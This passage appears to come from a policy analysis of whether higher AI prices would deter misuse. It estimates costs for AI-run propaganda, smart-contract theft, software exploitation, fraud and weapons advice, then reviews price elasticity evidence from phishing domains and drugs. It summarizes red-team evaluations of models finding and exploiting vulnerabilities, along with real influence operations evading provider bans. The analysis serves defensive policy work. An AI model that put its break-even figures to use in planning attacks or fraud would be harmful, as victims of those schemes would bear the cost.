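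Musser estimates that adapting an open-weight model costs $600 up front, based on a 2023 project that brought such a model close to GPT-3.5. Musser calculates that a propaganda operation would recover this cost after roughly 130,000 posts if the alternative were an equally good API with a 0.1% detection rate. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts. Even a large government program would struggle to justify that expense, because better free models would probably appear before it broke even.

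Real propagandists may not compare their options this carefully. Musser points out that organizations can stick with a familiar tool, and that a department whose budget depends on its headcount has little reason to replace its employees. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude even though open-weight models were available. The operators included Russian state media staff and commercial firms in France and Turkey. Some concealed their access with foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and third-party services. They evidently thought Claude was worth the trouble, or had not looked hard for an alternative. Such operators might tolerate a larger price rise than Musser's formula allows.

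### Accounts, advertising and quality

Musser counts only the cost of producing text and acknowledges that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more. An operation needs those accounts whether people or AI write the posts, so leaving them out does not affect the comparison between the two, but it exaggerates how much a higher token price would affect the decision to run the operation at all. If accounts and distribution cost 20 cents a post on top of 10 cents for writing with Fable, tokens make up about 0.7% of the total.

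Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives some idea of these other costs. One network, run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russians, spent around $21,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads. At Fable's rate, that would pay for the output tokens in 13 million short drafts. Some of the network's fake profiles appear to have come from account farms, businesses that create accounts for sale. A Russian network that targeted Hungary spent about $1,400 on ads and used proxy servers to hide its location. An Israeli network spent only about $100 on ads but had more than 1,200 Facebook and Instagram accounts.

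Musser also treats every usable post as equally valuable, whether a person or a model wrote it. Language models can write fluently in the target's language and avoid the repeated text that has often exposed fake accounts. If the models' posts are more convincing, propagandists may keep using AI even when hiring people would be cheaper. Meta found AI-generated content in every influence network it described in the report, including videos of invented people that matched their profile photos. Comparing only the cost of text leaves out most of the appeal of such material.

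Better text does not necessarily make a network harder to find. Meta says its detection methods still work because they look for suspicious behavior, technical traces and connections between accounts. Replacing a thousand accounts could easily cost a propagandist more than any plausible increase in the price of text would.

### Without a human reviewer

In Musser's analysis, human review accounts for most of the cost of an AI-assisted post. In 2023, Musser thought that most operations would need a reviewer, except perhaps campaigns meant to distract people, where the quality of each post matters little. More recent evidence suggests that some operations largely do without human review.

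Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether an AI model could do the reviewer's job. Four small models, three of them open-weight, replied to 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight invented people, from a sarcastic right-winger to an aggressive far-left activist. A copy of one of the models scored the replies for style, tone and political stance. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, and the typical score was above 4 out of 5. Everything ran on ordinary hardware. Scores varied much less between models than between the invented people, which suggests that a cheaper model may do nearly as well on this task. But Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone or compare the small models with the best ones on sale, and one model scored its own replies along with the others.

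Real campaigns now show similar automation. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used Chinese open-weight models to run hundreds of AI agents, which opened fake accounts and posted from them with little human involvement. US officials and researchers called the campaigns crude, though nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes a network of 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts that may be part of the same campaign. Meta said AI had made some of the network's content, which is a weaker claim than full automation.

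Meta also found that the Israeli network had connected its accounts to an AI company's API to produce comments automatically. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency's software requested each article in a fixed format, ready to publish. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of pro-Russian news sites, found that the operators had published parts of their instructions to the AI along with the articles. Anyone who read the articles carefully would probably have noticed the instructions.

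Other operations still keep people in charge of the text. In several of Anthropic's cases, newsrooms with human staff used Claude as a kind of junior editor. One Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write the criteria for scoring the staff's articles and recommend which employees to fire.

Without a reviewer, the wage term disappears from the inequality, and a usable post costs only IC/p. If 75% of drafts are usable, ten million usable posts would require about $21,000 of output tokens from Fable or less than $300 from Luna, compared with $4.4 million for manual writing. Doubling the token price would double the cost of the text, whereas it adds only about 2% when a person reviews Fable's drafts. Yet Fable's price would have to rise about 206-fold before manual writing became cheaper, up from 160-fold with a reviewer. An operation on a fixed text budget might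 produce fewer posts after a price rise, but even a small advertising budget would cover the difference.

Removing the reviewer also weakens the reason to pay for a better model. When a person checks every draft, a model that writes fewer bad drafts saves wages. Without a reviewer, a bad draft costs only its tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash would produce a usable post for about 1/200 of Fable's price, even if it worked only 90% as well. A fully automated operation would need some other reason to use Fable, such as more persuasive posts. Raising Fable's price would not affect an operation that had already chosen DeepSeek.

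These calculations assume that the AI only writes the post. Replacing the human reviewer with another model uses more tokens, and Olejnik ran ten checks on each reply. If each check reads 500 tokens and writes 50, the ten checks cost 6 cents with Fable, compared with 7.3 cents for a human reviewer, so a price rise of about 22% would make the human cheaper. With Luna, the same checks cost less than a tenth of a cent.

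Agents that manage accounts and follow discussions may use far more tokens. Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each post it publishes. With Fable, each post would cost 20 cents, twice as much as one from the human-reviewed operation, though the agent would also do some of the account work. If Fable's price slightly more than doubled, a post would cost 44 cents, the same as a manual one. A realistic price rise could therefore change the operator's decision, but the operator could also switch to DeepSeek V4 Flash and pay about 0.2 cents per post.

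Automation could also make bans less effective. Musser's penalty for a ban is the cost of the time a worker spends getting back into the service. If agents could do that work and cut the penalty from $6.84 to 50 cents, the detection rate needed to make manual writing cheaper than unreviewed Fable posts would rise from about 5% to 66% per draft. If a ban cost nothing, no detection rate would make manual writing cheaper.

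Cheap text does not guarantee an audience. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) says that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether they change public opinion. Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases, including the French agency's thousands of articles, attracted little or no genuine engagement. The campaigns that reached the most people used state media, including FM radio and global television. Those outlets already have staff, equipment and an audience, so a higher token price would probably affect these campaigns least.

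## How much of the cost of hacking, fraud and weapons projects is AI?

In a propaganda operation where people review the posts, tokens make up about 2% of the cost of each post at Fable's rate. Some kinds of theft need no reviewers, fake accounts or audience, so the model can account for almost the entire cost. In a weapons project, the model's share of the cost may be too small to notice.

The price rise needed to deter an attacker depends on the attacker's expected income, alternatives and cash, as well as on AI's share of the cost. Suppose an attacker spends A on AI and O on everything else, expects to take in G, and could make a profit of R some other way. If the price of AI rises beyond a factor of (G − O − R)/A, the alternative is more profitable and the attacker stops using AI. An attacker with only B in cash may run out of money sooner, at a factor of (B − O)/A, where O now includes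 only cash costs.

### Theft from blockchains

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much an AI-run theft would cost and how much it would bring in. They worked in a research program run by Anthropic and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. They studied thefts from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. Anyone can read the code. A flaw may let a stranger withdraw other people's money, so the researchers could put a dollar value on each flaw.

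In a simulation that put no real money at risk, OpenAI's GPT-5 examined 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, once each. All were launched on one blockchain between April and October 2025 and had verified code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade. The scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 together. The profit was $218, so a 6.3% rise in the scan's cost would have erased it.

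Small differences in the experiment would have changed that figure substantially. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the test but nearly $19,000 at its peak in June. At that peak, the scan would have brought in about $20,000, and the price of GPT-5 could have risen almost sixfold before the profit disappeared. Most of the money was spent on contracts in which the model found nothing. If an attacker had filtered out half of those contracts without losing either flaw, the price could have doubled before the profit disappeared.

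Other changes would have turned the profit into a loss. The $3,476 covers only the model, and eleven hours of the attacker's time at $20 an hour would have used up the $218. The attacker would also have had rivals. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money from one contract while the researchers were still arranging to do so. Four days after the AI found the flaw in the other contract, a thief drained about $1,000 from it. If rivals reached half of such contracts first, the scan would earn about $1,850 on average and still cost $3,476.

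Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, put this competition into a formula. A share ρ of contracts has a flaw worth V, a scan costs c, and an attacker and a defender with the same AI tool each have an even chance of finding the flaw first. The attacker's average profit per scan is:

ρV/2 − c

The attacker breaks even when the money at risk, V, equals 2c/ρ. If a scan costs $3 (c) and one contract in 1,000 has a flaw (ρ), the attacker breaks even at $6,000. A defender who earns a reward of 10% of the money at risk breaks even at $60,000. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because the formula assumes that one side or the other always finds the flaw.

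Both thresholds rise in proportion to the cost of a scan. If that cost doubles, a contract must hold $12,000 before attackers profit from scanning it and $120,000 before defenders do. Contracts holding between $6,000 and $12,000 are then no longer worth attacking, but a contract holding $1 million stays worth attacking until the cost has risen about 167-fold. Doubling the cost also means defenders no longer profit from scanning contracts that hold between $60,000 and $120,000, which are still worth attacking.

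An attacker can also respond to a higher price by using a cheaper model. Gervais and Zhou tested six models on 36 contracts that real attackers had robbed. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its runs, at an average of $3.59 per run, and o3 succeeded in 43%, at 35 cents per run. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and there are no rival attackers, o3-pro is more profitable than o3 only when a flaw is worth more than about $29,000. If the price of o3-pro doubled, that threshold would rise to about $61,000, and many attackers would use o3 instead.

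A smaller model may be just as good for part of the work. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 tasks that involved stealing funds from smart contracts, scoring 61% to Opus's 58%. But Opus was far better at finding the flaws. An attacker could therefore pay for the larger model to find flaws and use the smaller one to exploit them.

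The 6% margin is for models from autumn 2025. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested newer Claude models on 12 contracts whose flaws came to light in 2026. With eight attempts at each contract, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Since Opus 4.5, the amount that Anthropic's leading models can take in such tests has doubled every 0.7 months.

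The $35 million is income before expenses. Cheng and colleagues chose contracts they knew were vulnerable, while a thief would have to find them among many sound ones. But at $1.22 each, $35 million would pay for nearly 29 million scans. The cost per successful exploit has probably fallen too, since Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for one fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models.

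A few large finds account for most of the money. In the 2025 tests on contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, two contracts made up 92% of the value. An attacker who scans contracts pays about a dollar for each small chance at a large find, and a 6% price rise would hardly deter them. Repeating the 2,849-contract scan with a current model would show how large the profit margin has become.

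### Breaking into other software

To rob or extort most companies, an attacker has to get in, stay hidden, find something valuable and turn it into cash. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) divide an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to the final theft or sabotage. They argue that the main danger of AI is that it could sharply cut the cost of the stages that used to take the most time and skill, such as finding a previously unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months.

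*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some prices for that stage. About a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 altogether and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the researchers say this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost roughly $10,000.

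Turning a flaw into a working attack costs extra. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic did this with a known Linux flaw in under a day for less than $2,000. Finding a new flaw and turning it into an attack might therefore cost about $22,000, although some flaws will never be useful to an attacker.

If a ransomware gang spends $1 million on a campaign, $22,000 for AI is about 2% of the cost. If a human expert would do the same work for $100,000, the gang would keep using AI until the price of AI had risen about 4.5-fold, then hire the expert and continue the campaign.

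For a gang with $50,000, the same $22,000 search is a serious expense. If everything else costs $15,000, AI makes up 59% of the total, and a 60% rise in its price would use up the gang's cash. The research institute RAND sorts cyber operations into five tiers, which Murray and colleagues use in their risk models. The bottom tier consists of amateurs, most of whom could not pay $22,000 for a search that might fail. The top tier consists of the highest-priority operations of institutions such as intelligence agencies, for which $22,000 is trivial. A higher price for this kind of search would mainly affect the tiers in between.

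Many break-ins do not need a new flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in the search for software flaws, cites evidence that companies can take more than six months to install a fix on 90% of their machines. Until then, an attacker can use a flaw that somebody else found and published. The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, yet the time from publication to attack has not noticeably changed. It may be too early to see an effect, but one would expect this if something other than finding flaws was holding most attackers back.

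A working exploit is only part of an attack. When an earlier Claude model wrote one for the Firefox browser, Anthropic pointed out that Firefox's sandbox, which limits what a hijacked page can do, would have contained it. An attacker would also have needed a way to get through the sandbox, reach victims and make money from them. Each of these steps adds to O in the formula and reduces AI's share of the cost.

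Profit margins can again be thin when someone else supplies the last step. *BountyBench* (2025) compares the cost of running AI agents with the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws. In one setting, an agent using DeepSeek-R1 spent $115 on tokens and earned $125, so a price rise of about 9% would have erased its profit. An agent using Claude 3.7 spent $203 and earned $1,025, so it would still have made a profit at five times the price. An agent using OpenAI's o3 spent $368 and earned nothing. The agents earned so few rewards that one lucky find could determine whether an agent made money.

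### Why small targets become worth attacking

For decades, working attacks on major software "were scarce specialist goods", according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws. People with the skill to produce them had little reason to bother with a program that had only a few hundred users. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain this with a simple equation:

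value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

The cost of an attack does not fall in proportion to the number of users. If an attack takes $1,000 of expert work and each victim yields 25 cents, the attacker needs 4,000 victims to break even. If the work costs $90, the attacker needs 360.

The $90 figure comes from an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. The researchers thought real attackers would probably not profit at that price. Even companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for a report of this type of flaw.

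If each victim yields 25 cents, an extension with 1,000 users is worth at most $250, and the attack would become unprofitable if the model's price rose only about 2.8-fold. Counting human labor, an even smaller rise would be enough. The researchers checked all 54 reports by hand. At half an hour per report and $20 an hour, that would cost $540, twice as much as the model. Better models can do more of the checking, which lowers the total cost but raises AI's share of it.

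Small companies, like unpopular programs, have been protected because attacking them wasn't worth an expert's time. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives the example of a software business with 50 employees. Expert hackers have left it alone because they had better things to do, not because its defenses were good. If AI can do the expert's work cheaply, the business loses that protection. Raising the price of AI would restore some of it, which is probably the strongest case for using price as a defense against hacking. A higher price would do little to protect a bank, which was always worth an expert's time.

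### Fraud

Carlini and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in fraud. Criminals can send the same crude message to millions of people or study one rich victim closely, but they have rarely been able to study many victims closely, because that takes human time. With AI, they can give every victim some individual attention. Whether a victim is worth defrauding then depends on how much that attention costs.

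Mass fraud is sensitive to the price of AI because the fraudster pays for every message and almost all of them earn nothing. Suppose a crew sends a million personalized messages and takes in an average of 1.2 cents from each, or $12,000 in total. Accounts and delivery cost $1,500, and writing the messages with Fable costs $8,000, which is 84% of the total cost. The crew makes a profit of $2,500. If it could instead make $1,500 by sending everyone the same standard message, which would bring in $3,000, it would earn more that way once Fable's price had risen by more than 12.5%.

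With GPT-6 Luna, the same million messages cost $100, only 6% of the total cost. The price would have to rise 90-fold before the standard message became the better choice. A crew can protect itself against price rises by choosing a small model, provided that its victims don't notice the difference. If the crew does give up AI, some people who would have fallen for a personal message will ignore the standard one, so the price rise prevents some of the harm even though the fraud continues.

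Targeted fraud has a different threshold. Suppose trying to deceive one person takes five hours of research and conversation at $20 an hour, and 2% of attempts work. The fraud is profitable only if the victim could lose more than $5,000. If AI does the same work equally well for $5, the threshold drops to $250. Raising the price of AI tenfold would lift it to $2,500. That would protect many people with modest savings, but not a company's finance director, who would be worth a human fraudster's time anyway.

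Carlini and colleagues also measured the cost of searching stolen data for something valuable. They used half a million publicly available emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords. Language models cost $60 to $100 and found more than 600. The researchers estimated that the model was worth its price if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A tenfold price rise would raise that threshold to about $4, and a thief who could not get $4 for a password would return to the conventional tool.

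Finding material for blackmail took a more capable model, which had to read everything a person had written and work out what they would want to hide. It found one employee's affair. Searching all 150 people's emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least about $20 per person. Few blackmailers would pay that to search a random person's inbox, though some would for a wealthy person's.

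The last stage of a theft can be cheap by comparison. In another of the team's tests, a model with access to a customer's logged-in bank account entered a $500 transfer, using about $3 of tokens. In practice, the bank would have asked the customer to confirm a transfer to someone new. Even if the attempt worked only one time in ten, it would bring in $50 on average, and the price of the model could rise almost 17-fold before the attempt stopped being profitable. Getting into the customer's account is the difficult part, and probably the expensive one.

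### Weapons

A group that tries to build a chemical or biological weapon has to pay for premises, equipment, materials and skilled labor. A model mostly provides advice. Five thousand 750-word answers from Fable would cost $2,200, assuming ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every visible one.

How much that matters depends on the size of the project. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin program cost about $69 million by Zhang's figures, so $2,200 of AI answers would have been 0.003% of its budget, and a thousandfold price rise would have added about 3% to the total. In a $50,000 project, the answers would make up about 4% of the budget, and a group that could raise another $20,000 could absorb a tenfold price rise. A stabbing that costs $75 needs no AI, so token prices would not affect it.

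A smaller price rise might affect someone working alone on a tight budget. Zhang's microbiology graduate, who has less than $1,000 but free use of a laboratory, would pay about $240 to ask three questions a day for six months. If the project also takes 500 hours of work, valued at $20 an hour, and $500 of other purchases, AI accounts for only about 2% of the total cost. But the graduate must pay for tokens in cash, and even with a full $1,000, the other purchases would leave only $500. If the price slightly more than doubled, the graduate could no longer afford the same use and would have to ask fewer questions or use a cheaper model.

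AI's share of the budget is also a poor measure of how much the advice is worth. If the 5,000 answers replaced a specialist who would charge $50,000, a group with enough money would keep paying for them until the price had risen about 23-fold. Many groups could not recruit such a specialist at any price, so they might pay even more. But advice is worthless to a group that cannot carry it out, and a higher token price does not make laboratory work harder.

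### Many easy questions or a few hard ones

These calculations assume that all answers cost about the same, but a user can also pay for more computation on a single answer. Ord examines what would follow if developers made most of their progress by using more computation per answer. In one scenario, training stops producing much better models at roughly the level of GPT-5, while the computation used for each answer grows a hundredfold.

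Anyone who needs millions of answers would be worse off. A given number of chips could run only a hundredth as many copies of the model, and at a constant price per token, the fraud crew's $8,000 bill would rise to $800,000. Stolen and open-weight models would lose much of their appeal because, as Kidd said about theft, whoever has the weights still has to pay to run them. Ord concludes that securing a model's weights would become somewhat less important, and that open-weight models would bring somewhat less benefit and less risk.

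For someone with only a few hard questions, the effect could be the opposite. Training a larger model makes every answer more expensive, but a user can reserve extra computation for the questions where it helps. Ord's example is a user who spends 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple one. At Fable's rate, 990 ordinary answers of 750 words and ten that use 1,000 times as many tokens would cost about $440, compared with $40,000 if all thousand answers used that many tokens.

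Weaker models could become dangerous if they used more computation for each answer. Ord suggests that a model might match one trained with 1,000 times as much computation by using 10,000 times as much for each answer. That would be far too expensive for mass fraud, but someone seeking information on how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon might need only a few answers. More models would be good enough for that person, including some that seemed harmless when their developers tested them with little computation.

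Ord mentions that results often stop improving at some point, however much computation the user adds, and that extra computation helps most with problems that have a checkable answer or take many steps. A model can test code by running it, but testing laboratory advice requires a laboratory. The argument may therefore apply better to hacking than to biology, although the consequences could be worst in biology.

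Anthropic's Firefox tests give a rough idea of how many more attempts an attacker would need with a weaker model. According to Help Net Security, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had 250 tries at turning known crashes into working exploits. Mythos succeeded 181 times and Opus twice. If each model's chance of success was the same on every try, Opus would need an average of 125 tries per exploit and Mythos 1.4, so an attacker using Opus would need about 90 times as many. That might be affordable for one exploit but not for a thousand. The attacker might need even more tries, because Opus's two successes may have come from unusually easy flaws. The tests were also easier than a real attack, since Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other defenses.

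The gap between the two models is also evidence against the scenario in which training stops helping. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. As long as new models improve this fast, an attacker may do better to wait for the next model than to buy 90 times as many attempts from the previous one.

The table below compares the examples. All the multiples except the blockchain scan's are based on hypothetical budgets or earnings, so differences of a few percent mean little. They also hold only if no cheaper model would do the job.

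| Harm | AI's share of cost | Price multiple that would matter | What happens at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of 2,849 blockchain contracts | Nearly 100% of measured cost | 1.06 | The profit disappears |
| The same scan, with the larger flaw at its peak value | Nearly 100% of measured cost | 5.8 | The profit disappears |
| Attack on a browser extension with 1,000 users | Nearly 100%, without human checking | 2.8 | The profit disappears |
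| New software flaw for a gang with $50,000 | 59% | 1.6 | The cash runs out |
| New software flaw for a $1 million ransomware campaign | 2% | 4.5 | The gang hires a human expert |
| Mass fraud with Fable | 84% | 1.13 | The crew sends a standard message |
| Mass fraud with GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 90 | The crew sends a standard message |
| Targeted fraud against someone with $4,000 to lose | Nearly 100% | 16 | The profit disappears |
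| Weapons advice for a graduate with $1,000 | 2%, including time | 2.1 | The cash runs out |
| Weapons advice for a $50,000 group project | 4% | 10 | The cash runs out |
| Weapons advice for a $69 million program | 0.003% | More than 1,000 | The program barely notices a thousandfold rise |

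## How strongly do offenders respond to prices?

Musser, Xiao and colleagues, and others have estimated what AI misuse costs attackers and calculated when an attacker should give up. They did not observe how real attackers responded to a price change. A direct test would compare the amount of misuse before and after a model's price changed.

Such a test would be hard to run. A provider can count only the misuse it detects, and it can't track anyone who moves to another company or to an open-weight model. Prices also tend to change when a better model comes out, which gives attackers another reason to change their behavior. OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 were closer to a clean experiment, because GPT-5.6 Luna's price fell far more than GPT-5.6 Terra's. OpenAI could compare how much misuse it caught on each model before and after the cuts, although part of any increase on Luna would come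 from people switching from Terra.

Other markets have a longer record of how offenders respond to prices. The most similar is the market for internet domain names, where criminals buy a cheap digital product in bulk from companies that mostly serve honest customers. Drugs, crime and alcohol are less similar to AI misuse, but research on them is more informative about how total activity responds to cost.

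### What an elasticity implies

Price elasticity is the percentage change in an activity for a one percent change in its price. With an elasticity of −0.3, a price rise of 1% reduces the activity by about 0.3%. For large price rises, simple multiplication fails: with an elasticity of −1.5, a doubled price would seem to cut the activity by 150%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the activity is multiplied by:

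(new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

A doubled price therefore leaves 2^−0.3, or 81%, of the activity in the first case and 2^−1.5, or 35%, in the second.

| Elasticity | Fall if the price doubles | Fall if the price rises tenfold | Price multiple that halves the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 19% | 50% | 10 |
| −0.9 | 46% | 87% | 2.2 |
| −1.5 | 65% | 97% | 1.6 |

If a provider doubled its price and the price elasticity were −0.3, its malicious customers would still buy most of what they bought before and would spend 62% more in total.

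### Phishing domains

In phishing, criminals set up a fake bank or delivery site and trick visitors into typing in their passwords. They often buy a domain name (an internet address such as example.com) for the site. Security companies soon put the name on a blocklist, so phishers have to keep buying new ones from registrars, companies that sell names at listed prices, sometimes through an API.

Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, examined which registrars and domain endings, such as .com or .top, phishers prefer. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, paid for the study. The researchers began with 534,000 web addresses that three phishing blocklists had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. Many belonged to legitimate sites that hackers had broken into, so they kept only domain names less than 90 days old that a registrar or the ending's operator took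 down within a month. They had price data for 14,474 of these.

For comparison, the researchers sampled about 15,400 domains from 19 million harmless ones created in the same period, in proportion to each registrar's market share. The combined sample had over 29,000 domains, about half of them malicious. They collected 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, including prices, discounts, payment methods and identity checks.

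Phishing domains cost $4.71 on average and legitimate ones $8.62, according to *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, an Internet Society article by Nosyk. Nearly half of the phishing domains cost $2 or less. But some phishers chose expensive names, such as usps.bar at $69, presumably to imitate the US Postal Service. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that cost matters less to attackers with a large supply of stolen credit cards.

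Cheap registrars may also differ from expensive ones in ways other than price, so the researchers built a statistical model to isolate the effect of price. It predicts the number of phishing domains for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending.

In the study's model, each extra dollar of registration price multiplies the expected number of phishing domains by e^−0.0676, or 0.935, and each extra dollar of discount multiplies it by e^0.398, or 1.49. A dollar added to the price therefore goes with a 6.5% fall, a dollar off the price with a 7.0% increase, and a dollar of discount with a 49% increase. The detailed results and the Internet Society article also separate price from discount, but give 6.6% for each dollar off the price. The study's abstract wrongly gives 49% as the increase in malicious domains for each dollar off the registration fee.

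A dollar saved is worth the same to a phisher whether it comes from a discount or a lower regular price, so the discount probably reflects something else about the seller. Registrars may offer discounts when they want more sales and ask few questions, or when a domain ending sells badly to honest customers. Applying the 49% increase per dollar to large discounts would also be a mistake, because compounded over $10 it implies 53 times as many phishing domains.

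The 6.6% figure is the better guide to what a higher price would do. Multiplying the price coefficient by the price gives an elasticity of about −0.32 at $4.71 and −0.14 at $2. A registrar that doubled its price from $4.71 could expect 27% fewer phishing domains, and one that doubled it from $2 could expect 13% fewer. To halve the number, a registrar would have to raise its price by about $10. These are modest responses for buyers who can switch registrars in minutes. If every registrar raised its price at once, phishers could not avoid the increase by switching, and the response would probably be smaller.

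AI models differ from one another more than domain names do, so an attacker who depends on one model's abilities may be even less willing to switch. But a fraud group that needs only fluent text can change models almost as easily as a phisher changes registrars.

The researchers also used a second model to test what distinguishes malicious domains from legitimate ones. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. Low prices also attract honest customers, so a higher price is a poor way to screen out criminals in this market.

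### What matters besides price

Several features of a registrar were much more strongly associated with phishing than its price was. The last column of the table converts each feature into the price change that would go with the same difference in phishing, using the coefficients from the first model.

| Feature offered or required | Difference in phishing domains | Equivalent price change |
|---|---|---|
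| API for registering domains or creating accounts | +401% | $24 cut |
| Free DNS service, which directs visitors to the site | +205% | $16 cut |
| Free web hosting | +88% | $9 cut |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | +30% | $4 cut |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% | $15 rise |
| Check that the email address or phone number works | −70% | $18 rise |
| Payment by bank transfer | −74% | $20 rise |

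The average phishing domain costs less than $5, so even making it free could not match the difference associated with an API. Automation saves phishers time on every purchase and makes it easier to open new accounts, which may also let them claim new-customer discounts repeatedly.

The evidence on other bulk tools is less clear. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) lists bulk registration among the features strongly associated with abuse. But the only bulk tool with its own variable in the model is free bulk search, which lets customers check the availability of many names at once, and it was associated with less phishing. Each additional thousand names a customer could check was associated with about 26% fewer phishing domains. Phishers may well buy in bulk, as earlier studies found spammers did, without caring much about bulk search.

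Some restricted endings require proof of identity, while others are open only to local residents or members of a profession, so the 63% does not measure identity checks alone. In the second model, restrictions lowered the odds that a domain was malicious by about 19%, which suggests that they deterred phishers more than honest customers. The email and phone checks had no such effect on the odds, despite the 70% difference in the first model. Registrars that make these checks may sell fewer domains to everyone.

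How carefully a company checks identities also matters. ICANN notes that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity verification, but .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused domain endings. An AI provider that asked for a passport but accepted a stolen one might still see a lot of misuse.

How quickly registrars took down phishing domains had almost no association with where phishers bought them. On average, a phishing domain survived for about an hour after it appeared on a blocklist, whether or not the researchers had reported it to the registrar. An hour may be enough to collect valuable passwords. Similarly, a ban does little to deter an AI user who already has the answers they wanted.

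### Where phishers go and how many there are

All these results are associations, which can mislead, because the researchers did not change anyone's prices and registrars do not set prices at random. For example, registrars that offered free security certificates had 81% fewer phishing domains. Phishers use these certificates too, so the free offer is unlikely to have driven them away. More likely, registrars that give away certificates differ from the others in some way the statistical model did not account for. The same could be true of registrars with low prices.

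Serious phishing problems may also lead registrars to introduce checks, which would make checks look less effective than they are. The data record what each registrar offered, not what phishers used. For example, phishers may pay by card at a registrar that accepts cryptocurrency. Tajalizadehkhoob says in *INFERMAL*, a set of ICANN slides, that the 401% figure for APIs would also change if the model included different factors.

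Even a perfect estimate from this study would measure where phishers buy domains, not how much phishing there is. Suppose two registrars each sell 100 domains to phishers. One raises its price, and 30 of its sales move to the other, so the first now sells 70 and the second 130. Comparing the two would show a strong response to price, although phishers still have 200 domains. Spammers did move to other domain endings when China's registry raised its price and tightened its rules.

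Total abuse is large. Aaron, a partner at the consultancy Interisle, reports that 8.5 million of the 85 million domain names registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com were already on blocklists for malicious activity. Interisle estimates that the true share of malicious registrations was about 20%. Five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted names, but 88% of ICANN-accredited registrars had some abuse.

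One malware operation registered at least 350,000 .bond domains through a single registrar. A price rise of one dollar per domain would have cost it at least $350,000, so it had good reason to look for a cheaper seller. If no registrar had been cheaper, it might have bought fewer domains or earned less from each. Estimating that response requires data on total demand, which economists have collected for illegal drugs.

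### Illegal drugs

*The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) reviews two generations of research on drug prices. The older generation includes a 2014 meta-analysis by the economist Craig Gallet, who combined 462 estimates from 42 studies and found an elasticity of −0.33. Payne and colleagues took 23 of those studies, added 12 newer ones and got an average of about −0.9. If drug prices doubled, drug use would fall by 20% under Gallet's estimate and by 46% under theirs.

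The two averages differ mainly because they measure different things. About half of the studies in Gallet's sample measured whether people used a drug at all. Payne and colleagues included only studies of how much users consumed, and that amount usually responds more to price than the decision to use does. Similarly, if AI prices rose, most fraud crews might stay in business but send fewer messages, so a count of crews would understate the effect.

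The average estimate for each drug was between about −0.8 and −1.1, but individual studies ranged from −2.44 to +0.51. The positive figure, for methamphetamine, may mean that the drug's quality rose along with its price. Many estimates come from surveys or from experiments in which users say what they would buy at hypothetical prices. For marijuana in the United States, two such experiments gave −1.37 and −1.75, while a study of users' reported purchases gave −0.67 to −0.79, so people may overstate how much they would cut back. However, when researchers followed 120 regular heroin users day by day and also asked them about hypothetical prices, both methods gave −0.8.

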